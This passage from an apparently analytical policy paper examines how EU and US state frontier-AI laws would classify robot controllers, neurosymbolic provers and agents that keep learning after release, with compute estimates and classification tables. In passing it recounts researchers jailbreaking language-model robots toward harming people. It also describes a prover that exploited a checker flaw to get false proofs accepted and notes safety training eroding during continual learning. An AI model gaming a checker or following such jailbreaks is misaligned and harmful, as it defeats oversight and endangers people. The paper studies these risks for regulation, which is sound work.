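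A sceptic could also question the incentive argument, because an agent gains from resisting control only if its goal extends beyond its assigned task and it can act on the people who supervise it. A planner confined to a simulated factory has no such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues can reply that their claim already depends on the agent having an opportunity, and that a developer cannot be sure a highly capable agent will lack one. That reply is persuasive for a planner with access to real computer networks, but much less so for one that schedules deliveries.

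*Position* (2025), which shares the concern about existential risk, argues that regulators should instead judge an agent by the sequences of actions it carries out autonomously. This test would cover an agent built on a language model that pursues a long plan, even if nobody designed it as a planner, and regulators would not need a theory of the agent's goals. But they can observe these sequences only once the agent is running, which is late for a law whose duties begin during training.

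## A robot controlled by a learned model

A robot's controller, like a self-play planner, produces actions, but these are physical movements, so a mistake can injure people nearby. The European Commission's indicative criterion lists language, images and video but not movement, and the state definition requires a model "designed for generality of output". How these laws classify a learned controller therefore depends mostly on what counts as its output, which is hard to settle because many robots now run on modified language models.

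### From camera images to motor commands

The usual design for a general-purpose robot controller is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Its developer takes a model that already handles images and text and trains it further to move a robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one in detail, from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion belong to its backbone, Google's openly available Gemma 3 model, and 860 million to an "action expert" that produces the movements. The system works in a loop:

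1. The robot supplies images from up to four cameras, with up to six recent frames from each, and the current positions of its joints. The user supplies an instruction such as "clean the kitchen".
2. A separate planning network of the same design breaks the instruction into short written steps, such as "open the fridge door". A person can write these steps instead.
3. The backbone converts the images into tokens and processes them together with the text.
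4. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 commands. Each command sets target positions for the joints or the gripper.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new sequence from fresh images. At 50 commands a second, 25 commands last half a second.

During training, software adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction. Most of the recordings show people operating robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence also used failed attempts, videos of people doing chores, and images and text from the web. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it.

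A world model predicts what will happen next in the robot's surroundings. π0.7 uses one with 14 billion parameters. It takes the current camera images and a step described in text, and generates images of what the cameras should show once the step is complete. The controller then searches for movements that lead from the current view to the generated one. Other world models predict the result of a particular movement, so a program can compare several movements before the robot makes any of them, much as MuZero does in games. *WLA³* (2026) lists several recent systems of this kind, along with some that predict video, language and action together. Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is pursuing world models that don't use language.

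### What current robots can do, and what they cost to train

Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 percent on tasks from the training data and range from 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar ones. In one test, a heavy two-armed industrial robot folded shirts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding laundry. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten experienced human operators who were also new to folding shirts with that robot.

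It is less clear how new the tasks were to the model. In the company's best-known example, a robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a different robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) also reports that the success rate rose from 5 percent without human guidance to 95 percent with it.

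Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, controls whole humanoid robots as well as industrial arms. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the company's own test results, which vary a great deal with the task:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arms with simple grippers | precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Humanoid | picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Humanoid | picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
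| Humanoid | unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid | screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

Google released a successor in November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA.

π0.7's backbone gives a starting point for estimating its training compute. Google's technical report on Gemma 3 puts the training of the 4-billion-parameter version at 4 trillion tokens:

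6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^22 operations

This is just short of the EU's 10^23 threshold, by a gap well within the error that the Commission accepts. If the robot training counts toward the same total, about 130 billion more tokens would take the full model past the threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about 3,300 trillion tokens. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a larger robot model, but even that would need about 330 trillion tokens. A robot developer is unlikely to collect that much from human demonstrations. It could pass the American threshold more easily by starting from a frontier language model or by training on an enormous amount of video.

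### An arm and a fleet

In the harmless version, a warehouse arm lifts parcels out of a bin and places them on a conveyor. Its developer adapted a small vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the training took 2 × 10^23 operations, including those used to train the backbone.

The dangerous version is a fleet of 10,000 humanoid robots that all run the same model and do skilled physical work without supervision. They weld, repair gas pipes, handle industrial chemicals and drive heavy machinery, and they are strong enough to overpower a person.

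No such fleet exists, and a robot that drops most of the light bulbs it tries to install is not close to being ready for one. But some heavy machines have begun working unsupervised. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a customer's wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab.

Suppose the fleet's model comes in two designs. One is a VLA that its developer built on a frontier language model. The other is a world model that learned from video and robot experience, takes its goals as pictures, and has never learned language. Both took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so any difference in how the laws classify them is not due to compute.

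### Is movement a general output?

A model's output can be general even if its format never changes. A language model only chooses the next token from a fixed list, but its output is general because text serves many purposes. A robot model's joint positions also serve many purposes if they can fold a shirt, make an espresso or load a truck. Like the planner's developer, a robot company could argue that its model has only one kind of output, a list of joint positions, but hardly any model would qualify if the format of the output decided the matter.

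The developer could reply that this reading makes the condition redundant, because the definition separately requires a model to be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Courts generally try to interpret a statute so that no phrase is redundant. The regulator could answer that one condition tests the developer's intention and the other tests the model's potential. For example, the warehouse arm's developer designed its model for one job, but another company with access to the weights might retrain it for many.

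That answer is persuasive, but the statutes don't define "output", so the condition remains disputed for a model that produces only movement. A developer that advertises its models as general would also find it hard to argue in court that it had designed a narrow product. Physical Intelligence, for example, describes its products as "general-purpose robotic foundation models" and its goal as "truly general physical intelligence".

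Adaptability is easier to show. Customers of Physical Intelligence upload their own recordings, retrain the company's model and run it on their own robots. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of metal parts for its own assembly. All of this could be described as one task, moving objects, but only at a level of abstraction where translation and programming are also one task, producing text.

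Tasks are better counted by the different skills they require, as are the planner's simulated environments. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, even though both trained on the same amount of data. Variety therefore mattered separately from quantity, which supports reading "broad" as "varied" where the statutes refer to a broad data set.

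It is harder to say whether the warehouse arm's own model is adaptable. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google's smallest new robot model can adjust to a different body with fewer than 200 examples. If retraining on that scale counts as adaptation, nearly every VLA meets the condition, however narrow its job. The arm's model does not meet it if the condition concerns only the finished product.

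### Language and images inside the robot

The indicative criterion depends on what a model can generate. Besides producing movement, π0.7 has a planning network that writes instructions and a world model that generates images from them, although the user may never see either. A provider could still treat the planner, the image generator and the controller as three separate models and argue that the controller generates only movement. Google already divides its system in a similar way, with Gemini Robotics ER 2 handling planning and conversation and passing physical tasks to the VLA.

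The controller may also be able to generate text, because Physical Intelligence kept training π0.7's backbone on text prediction and questions about images. The criterion covers models that "can generate" language, which suggests that an unused ability counts. A developer could dispute that its model meets the criterion if it had removed the part that outputs words or let the ability degrade.

Some VLAs represent movements as tokens, which also complicates classification. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) contrasts this method, which Google's earlier RT-2 used, with the continuous numbers that Physical Intelligence's models produce. A token that encodes a joint angle is probably not language in the Commission's sense, because a model cannot use it to communicate or reason. If such tokens did count as language, a developer could change a robot's legal status by encoding the same movements differently.

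A world model without language does not meet the criterion, but it would probably qualify under the same exception as the planner. The Act's recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision. Predicting the next moment of a video is self-supervision, and the recital does not mention language. The provider could object that a world model represents a physical system, and that the European Commission lists a model of "weather patterns or physical systems" among its examples of models outside the category. But the Commission excludes that model on the assumption that it performs only narrow tasks.

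The provider's best chance of avoiding the strictest duties is to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission recommends supporting a rebuttal with evidence such as benchmark results. A model without language would fail every test of programming, mathematics or biology. Tests of physical skill might give different results, but *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that few reliable ones exist. The provider could therefore honestly report poor results for a model whose robots could overpower people. The Commission could reject the argument, but it would have little evidence of its own.

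#### Who the provider is

Keeping its model in-house does not exempt a company that only operates robots from the EU rules. The European Commission considers a general-purpose model to be on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it provides to others. Using the model to control a fleet of robots that repairs customers' pipes would meet that description.

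Responsibility is less clear when one company trains the language model and another turns it into a robot controller. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the second company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For π0.7's backbone, a third is about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, enough to train the full model on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. A robot company could stay below that figure and still give a language model control of a wheel loader. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and DLA Piper argues that much less retraining could do this. Teaching a language model to operate machinery is a strong example of such a change.

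### How the three designs are classified

| Condition | Warehouse arm | Fleet, built on a language model | Fleet, world model without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met | met |
| State: trained on a broad data set | met | met | met |
| State: designed for generality of output | not met | met | disputed |
| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | disputed | met | met |
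| State: more than 10^26 operations | not met | met | met |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **no** | **yes** | **disputed** |
| EU: more than 10^23 operations | met | met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | disputed | met | not met |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | not met | met | met |
| **General-purpose AI model?** | **no** | **yes** | **yes, probably** |
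| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **no** | **yes** | **yes, but open to rebuttal** |

The two fleets would do the same work and pose the same danger, but the state definition clearly covers only the fleet whose model can also write text.

Both laws correctly exclude the warehouse arm. Its exclusion would be less certain if its developer had started from a frontier language model, because the state definition counts the original training run and does not specify who must have carried it out. The arm's model would then exceed 10^26 operations, and only the developer's narrow purpose would clearly keep it outside the law. A company that sold the same model for other jobs could lose that protection.

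Under-inclusion is the more serious problem, and the compute threshold is its most likely cause. π0.7 matched skilled human operators at folding shirts with a backbone trained with about a thousandth of the 10^26 operations in the American threshold. If physical skill continues to require so little compute, a dangerous fleet could run on a model far below that threshold, whatever a court decided about its output. Robot companies can also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier state duties. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation but had no revenue.

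### When physical harm counts as catastrophic

The harms described in the state statutes fit robots better than the definition of a frontier model does. The statutes define catastrophic risk to include conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or assault if a human did it, and a robot's movement is clearly conduct. If the fleet attacked a crowd on its own initiative and seriously injured 51 people, the incident would fit that description and meet the minimum number of victims.

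Accidents are harder to classify because murder and assault normally require a particular state of mind. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a group of robots that get stuck together and run people over while trying to free themselves. A human who did this by mistake might be guilty of manslaughter or of no crime, and the statutes don't list manslaughter or negligence. An accident that killed sixty people could therefore fall outside this part of the definition.

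A prosecutor can sometimes prove murder by showing that the killer consciously disregarded a danger to life. A robot's world model could provide unusually concrete evidence for comparing the robot's conduct with a human's. If the model's records showed that it predicted a collision with people and selected the movement anyway, a lawyer could argue that a human who acted on the same information would have committed murder. This reading is open to dispute because no statute explains how to translate a prediction into a state of mind.

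Deliberate misuse exposes another gap in the laws. Perlo and colleagues recount how researchers bypassed the safeguards of robots that run on language models and directed them toward tasks such as detonating explosives and colliding with people. The robots' conduct might count as unsupervised if an attacker gave the fleet one order and left, but it would have human oversight if he steered each robot himself. The provisions on weapons and on evading control would rarely apply, since ordinary explosives are not among the listed weapons and robots that obey the attacker are not evading control.

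The single-incident rule matters more for a fleet than for one machine. Suppose a faulty update causes one robot in each of sixty cities to injure one person on the same afternoon. A developer would count sixty incidents with one victim each, while a regulator would count one incident with sixty victims because a single update caused all the injuries. The regulator's reading suits a law on large-scale risk, because the shared model makes simultaneous failure possible, but the statutes do not specify whether a common cause is enough to make the injuries a single incident.

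### Would product-safety law be enough?

Someone who favors narrow AI laws could accept all these gaps and reply that other laws already regulate dangerous machines. This is a serious objection in the EU, where the Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers many types of robot and addresses hazards from unsafe materials to people trapped inside a machine. According to Perlo and colleagues, it expressly covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying autonomy. Manufacturers must show that a machine is safe before selling it, and certain categories require independent assessors.

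The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, these rules covered AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery, if the product needed independent assessment, and AI in listed sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure and policing. They require risk management, records, human oversight and protection against cyberattack. They do not depend on training compute or on whether a model generates language.

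Together these laws suit the warehouse arm very well. An inspector can examine its reach, its emergency stop and its behavior when someone enters the work area. The Machinery Regulation forbids a machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and the arm has both.

The owner of a general-purpose robot fleet buys it for tasks that nobody listed in advance, in buildings that no inspector has seen. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test locks and materials to evaluate such machines, and they find that suitable certification does not yet exist. They also find the rules on monitoring unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine at all times, but it does not specify whether this means intervening in real time or sending a software update later. They describe the rules on record-keeping as contradictory, since one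 law requires keeping records for a year and the other for at least six months. A manufacturer could satisfy both by keeping everything for a year.

Product-safety law regulates the finished machine, while frontier AI laws regulate the model that controls it. Inspecting one humanoid reveals little about what would happen if an attacker gained control of all 10,000, or if every robot misread the same situation at once. Product-safety duties also begin only once there is a product, and by then the developer has already trained the model and may have let it be stolen. A machine that passes inspection may also change afterwards if it keeps learning on the job.

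The objection is much weaker in the United States, where the state definition applies, because the EU's machinery rules don't protect people there. Perlo and colleagues found that American rules for autonomous machines mostly cover vehicles and drones. They thought a proposed federal program for automated vehicles could serve as a model for other robots, but it was unclear which agency would run it.

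## A system that joins a neural network to symbolic reasoning

A neurosymbolic system pairs a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules, such as a list of geometry theorems or a proof checker. Much of its ability can come from software that nobody trained, but the frontier AI laws measure training. Anyone classifying such a system therefore has to decide whether the "model" is the network alone or the network together with its rules, search program and checker.

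### How the network and the rules share the work

Suppose a triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, explain how AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry prover, handles a problem this simple:

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the given facts and derives every statement it can. It runs out of new statements before it reaches the conclusion.
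2. A small language model reads the problem and suggests an addition to the figure, the midpoint D of BC.
3. The engine runs again. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

On harder problems, the last two steps repeat up to 16 times. The engine can't make the suggestions itself because a figure allows infinitely many additions. The network learned to make these suggestions by training on 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine had derived from random figures, without human examples.

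Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduces AlphaProof, which covers more of mathematics. It works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For the triangle problem, someone would first write the statement in Lean. The network would then propose a single step, such as adding the midpoint, and Lean would run it and return what remained to be proved. A search program adapted from the one in AlphaZero chooses what to explore next.

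*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover with the same design. A step can split a problem into parts, as when a proof by induction treats the starting case separately. The prover needs only one step that works at each point, but it must prove every part that the step leaves. Its finished proofs become training data for the network.

In another design, a language model writes programs, and an evaluator runs them and scores the results. The system keeps the best programs and gives them back to the language model as starting points. This wouldn't help much with the triangle, because the method needs solutions that can be better or worse, and a proof is either valid or invalid. One such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, was applied to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three lying in a line. FunSearch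 found larger sets than mathematicians had known but did not settle the general question, so Chen and Jiang (2026) overstate the result in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* when they credit it with solving the problem.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies this method to longer programs. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. The language models' weights stay fixed during a run, so the system's progress accumulates in its stored programs.

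### What the systems have achieved

Trinh and his colleagues tested several solvers on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results clearly show what each part of the system contributes.

| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written heuristics | 18 |
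| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solves 14 problems without any network, more than half of the full system's 25. Adding GPT-4 to the engine raises its score by one problem, while adding AlphaGeometry's own network, which has only 151 million parameters, raises it by 11. The published settings imply that training this network took roughly 5 × 10^21 operations, a twentieth of the EU's lowest compute threshold.

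At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with human contestants is loose because people translated the problems into formal language for the systems. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

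Formal provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. AxiomProver and another prover, Harmonic's Aristotle, have also formalized solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

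Many of the strongest provers are now large language models that use Lean as a tool. They do much the same job as smaller provers but use more compute. Kripner and Straka trained and tested their prover with about 3.8 × 10^20 operations, and it solved 50.8 percent of a standard test set. BFS-Prover, which solved 73 percent, started from a language model whose pretraining alone took about 7.6 × 10^23 operations. Both systems only prove theorems, but only BFS-Prover's compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^23. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small provers could compete with large language models at equal compute.

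### A theorem prover and a flaw finder

The harmless version is a theorem prover of AlphaProof's design. It takes a formal statement and returns a proof or a disproof.

The dangerous version uses the same design to find and exploit flaws in software. Its neural network proposes steps, and its symbolic part computes what the target program would do and checks whether an attack succeeds. By the end of training, the system can break into widely used systems without human oversight. Such a break-in would count as a cyberattack under the state statutes.

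An incident during the development of NanoProof makes this version easier to imagine. The prover found 12 false proofs that an interface to Lean accepted because the interface skipped a check. Nobody had trained the prover to look for software flaws, but the search rewarded anything the interface accepted. The full version of Lean rejected the one false proof that Kripner and Straka reproduce.

Researchers also use similar methods for defense. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) combines AlphaZero-style learning with Tamarin, a symbolic prover for security protocols. Tamarin can prove that a protocol has a security property or produce an attack that violates it, so the same output could be useful to a defender or an attacker.

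### Where the model ends

The text of the EU AI Act favors a narrow reading, in which the model is only the trained network. Under Recital 97, a model is a component of an AI system and needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A search program and a proof checker fit the description of further components.

The state statutes partly support the same reading. The Illinois General Assembly defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software", and the exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software uses similar words. Both provisions treat a model as separate from the programs around it. But California and New York define an AI model as a kind of machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs. A lawyer could argue that AlphaGeometry's network and engine form one such system, since neither solves hard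 problems without the other.

Even the trained part may not be a single model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes AlphaProof as having two networks, a "formalizer" that translates problems into Lean and a "solver" that proves them. The solver is the natural one to treat as the model when applying these laws, because the formalizer mainly supplied it with training problems.

The narrow reading fits better with the rest of the state definition, which refers to the data a model was trained on and the compute used to train it. Hand-written rules involve no training, so neither criterion applies to them. The wide reading would make less difference than it might seem, because counting the rules as part of the model would not add any training compute.

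The choice could matter more after an incident. On the narrow reading, a developer could argue that its symbolic engine caused the harm and that the network did not "materially contribute". A court might test that claim by running the engine alone to see whether it could have done the same thing. AlphaGeometry's engine, run alone, solved 14 of the 30 geometry problems.

### Abilities outside the weights

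Under the statutes, only a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts can be a model weight. Several parts of a neurosymbolic system affect its output without meeting this definition:

- A geometry rule is not a numerical parameter, and nobody adjusted it through training.
- A program that AlphaEvolve has improved is not a numerical parameter either, although someone could describe the process of selection as training.
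- The constant that controls how adventurously NanoProof searches is a number, but Kripner and Straka set it by hand.

None of these parts adds to training compute the way learning does. If security experts wrote ten thousand rules about how software fails, the flaw finder could become far more dangerous while its training compute stayed the same. If the developer instead used the rules to generate examples and trained the network on them, that training would add to the compute total. AlphaGeometry's developers did something similar, and pretraining the network on the engine's proofs raised the system's score from 21 to 25.

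The definition also limits what a developer must protect. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased model weights, and the theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Suppose the flaw finder saves each successful attack in a library of reusable programs. After a year, a thief might prefer the library to the network, since the programs would run without the network. The specific rules on securing weights would not apply to the library, even if the network were a frontier model. The developer might still have to address the library under the general duty to manage catastrophic risk.

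### Does search count as training?

Searching with a fixed network counts as using the system, not training it, so the search adds nothing to training compute. Excluding search is practical because a model's legal status would otherwise depend on how long customers ran it, which its developer could not know in advance.

AlphaProof is harder to classify because it also trained itself during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, proved as many as it could, and trained on those proofs until it could solve the original. Kripner and Straka estimate its compute from the reported chip time, assuming the chips always ran at peak speed. The last column assumes half that speed, as in the estimate for AlphaZero.

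| Stage | Chip-days | Operations at peak speed | Operations at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 10 | 7.9 × 10^20 | 4.0 × 10^20 |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on 244 test problems | 122,000 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **302,010** | **2.4 × 10^25** | **1.2 × 10^25** |

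At half speed, AlphaProof passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations only if its training on test problems counts. This estimate is rough, and it has no legal effect if AlphaProof is too narrow to be a general-purpose model, but a real system is already close enough to the threshold that it matters whether such training counts.

A developer could argue that this training is only a form of search. On a forum for Lean users, Rute and Josephson (2024) discussed reinforcement learning on a single problem as a way to share results among many parallel searches. On that view, the changed weights are a temporary record of the search, which the developer can delete once it has the answer.

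A regulator could reply that the state definition counts reinforcement learning and does not limit it to the period before release. As with the planner's games, acting and learning from the result are parts of one process. The comparison isn't exact, because the games only trained the planner, while AlphaProof's search also produces the answer the user wants. The better reading is probably that search counts while its results are being used to retrain the network, but a court could decide to count only the updates to the network.

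An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the prover and the flaw finder each took 2 × 10^25 operations to train originally and later used 10^26 operations for search. Updating the network during that search takes another 10^24 operations.

| What the developer does | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the network fixed | 2 × 10^25 | no |
| Retrains it, and only the updates count | 2.1 × 10^25 | no |
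| Retrains it, and the search counts too | about 1.2 × 10^26 | yes |
| Retrains 100 separate copies, one per problem, and the search counts too | about 2.1 × 10^25 each | no |

Developers could use the approach in the last row to stay below the American threshold easily. They would start every problem from the original network and treat each retrained copy as a separate model, so each model's total would include only a hundredth of the search. The statutes don't specify whether to combine the totals for copies that share an origin and last for a few days. In the EU, the original training already exceeds 10^25, so these choices wouldn't affect the presumption of systemic risk.

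Developers can measure the computation used for search even where it doesn't count. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that an earlier version of its system used 18 days of chip time per problem and solved 331 of 660. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports 23,040 chip-hours for generating training data with another company's model, including failed attempts and idle time. At half of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10^22 operations. A rule requiring developers to report search separately from training would therefore be workable.

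### How the two systems are classified

Both systems retrain one copy of their network while they search, so their compute is the same.

| Condition | Theorem prover | Flaw finder |
|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met |
| State: trained on a broad data set | disputed | disputed |
| State: designed for generality of output | not met | not met |
| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | disputed | disputed |
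| State: more than 10^26 operations | disputed | disputed |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **no** | **no** |
| EU: more than 10^23 operations | met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | met | met |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | not met | disputed |
| **General-purpose AI model?** | **no** | **disputed** |
| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **no** | **only if general-purpose** |

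The networks learned from code, mathematical text and millions of formal problems, all varied material from a fairly narrow field. Adaptability is disputed because formal proof already has uses in software verification, cryptography, physics and chemistry, so another developer might retrain the prover for quite different work. But both developers designed their systems for one purpose, which is enough to exclude them under the state definition.

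Lean proofs and attack programs are code, which the Commission counts as language. But the prover performs only one task, like the speech transcription model in the Commission's example, and the flaw finder's provider would make the same comparison. A regulator could answer that reading unfamiliar software, writing programs and operating inside a computer network are different skills. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker because the flaw finder only attacks computers.

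The state definition therefore misses the dangerous version, and the EU test may miss it too. The result would be different for a system built like AlphaEvolve on a frontier language model, because the language model itself would be covered. But the language model's developer would have the duties, and might know nothing about the system. A company that added only an evaluator and a library of stored attacks would not become the developer of a frontier model, because it would train nothing.

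### A broader category, the "AI system"

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, a category that doesn't depend on training compute. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm that this inference can rely on logic and encoded knowledge as well as machine learning. Their examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches include expert systems, deductive engines and search methods.

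The guidelines exclude "classical heuristics", which apply predefined rules without learning from data. Their example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes each side will choose its best one. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of deductive engines and search methods, because a minimax program and AlphaGeometry's engine both search with rules that people wrote.

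The simplest version of an almost entirely symbolic flaw finder has a deductive engine and rules written by security experts, which makes it an AI system under the guidelines' examples. If its developer adds hand-written scores that determine where the engine searches first, the program starts to resemble the chess program that the guidelines exclude. Adding a small network to improve the search could raise another objection to classifying it as an AI system, because the guidelines also exclude some systems that use "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" to speed up optimization.

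In AlphaGeometry, comparable additions raised the number of problems the engine solved from 14 to 18 with human heuristics and to 25 with the network. A provider could therefore argue that its program was leaving the definition as it became more capable. The argument is weak for the version with a network, because the exclusion concerns faster ways of doing established calculations, and AlphaGeometry with its network solved problems that the engine alone could not. The argument is stronger for the version with hand-written scores, whose status is disputed.

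The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization, criticized the guidelines when the Commission first published them. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points out that the Act's recital 12 requires a system to enable "learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of these should be enough. On that reading, a symbolic prover clearly qualifies because it reasons. ICCL also objects to the guidelines' suggestion that long-established use indicates "basic data processing", but the Commission kept this wording in the July 2025 version.

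ICCL is right that a method's age is a poor test. Symbolic reasoning is one of the oldest approaches to AI, but its age doesn't make an attack that relies on it less harmful. The Commission does need some limit, since the definition could otherwise cover ordinary spreadsheets, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically. But a limit based on what a program can infer would fit the recital better than one based on the method's age.

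A mostly symbolic flaw finder could qualify as an AI system under the Act without its developer having to test or report its ability to attack. The European Commission notes that the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems, and the Act does not list cyberattack as a prohibited practice or a high-risk use.

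## An agent that keeps learning after release

The flaw finder could save its successful attacks and reuse them, so it would improve even if its network stayed the same. An agent that keeps learning after release also builds up experience in use, and it may change its network. Engineers call this continual learning. It complicates frontier AI laws because the agent's classification can depend on the date. Its training compute keeps rising while customers use it, and it may behave differently a few months after the developer tested it.

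### Three ways to learn in use

The most direct method is to keep changing the model's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in September 2025 how it does this with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The editor records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion, and reinforcement learning then makes successful kinds of suggestion more likely. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

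0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to suggest something only when p is above one in four. Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

A model can also have a built-in memory that lasts from one task to the next. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes HOPE, a Google design that treats a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another. Parts of its memory update at different speeds, so the fast parts can absorb recent events while the slow parts preserve older knowledge. The paper reports "promising results" on tests that include continual learning and absorbing new facts. These laboratory tests don't show that an agent could learn reliably over months of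 use by customers.

The third method stores what the agent learns in notes or tools and leaves the model unchanged. After each task, the agent can write down what worked and save useful programs. It can then read the notes before the next task. Researchers at Stanford and the AI company SambaNova published one such method, ACE, in October 2025. It divides the work among three roles. One attempts the task, another looks for lessons in the attempt, and the third adds them to a list. The researchers reported an average gain of 10.6 percent over other methods on agent tasks.

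All three methods can make an agent lose earlier skills. Storing new facts in a model's weights can overwrite values that older skills depend on, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, researchers at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested its general knowledge. Its score fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 11 percent when they updated just the memory slots most specific to the new facts. Notes can deteriorate too. In one test in the ACE paper, a model rewrote all its notes at every step, and a single rewrite cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model achieved without notes.

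Forgetting matters for safety because refusing a dangerous request is also a learned behavior. A model could lose some of its safety training while it learns something unrelated, and its developer's published risk assessment would then be out of date.

### A code completer and an office agent

A code-completion model like Cursor's is a harmless example of a system that keeps learning after release. Its developer adapted a large language model to suggest a few lines of code at a time and updates it every day using programmers' reactions.

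The dangerous version is a general office agent that writes reports, checks accounts and maintains its customers' computer networks. At release it cannot break into a well-defended system. It learns from every fault it repairs, including security flaws, and by day 60 it can carry out an intrusion from start to finish without human oversight. Its developer did not plan this and has not tested for it since release.

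Suppose each model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train before release and takes another 2 × 10^23 a day after it. That is a lot of compute for a code completer, but the models are given the same figures so that compute does not decide the comparison. By the European Commission's hardware method, the daily training would require about 4,700 Nvidia H100 chips running around the clock at half their peak speed.

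### Crossing the threshold after release

The state definition counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies, and it sets no date after which they stop counting. After d days, the total is:

training compute = 6 × 10^25 + d × (2 × 10^23)

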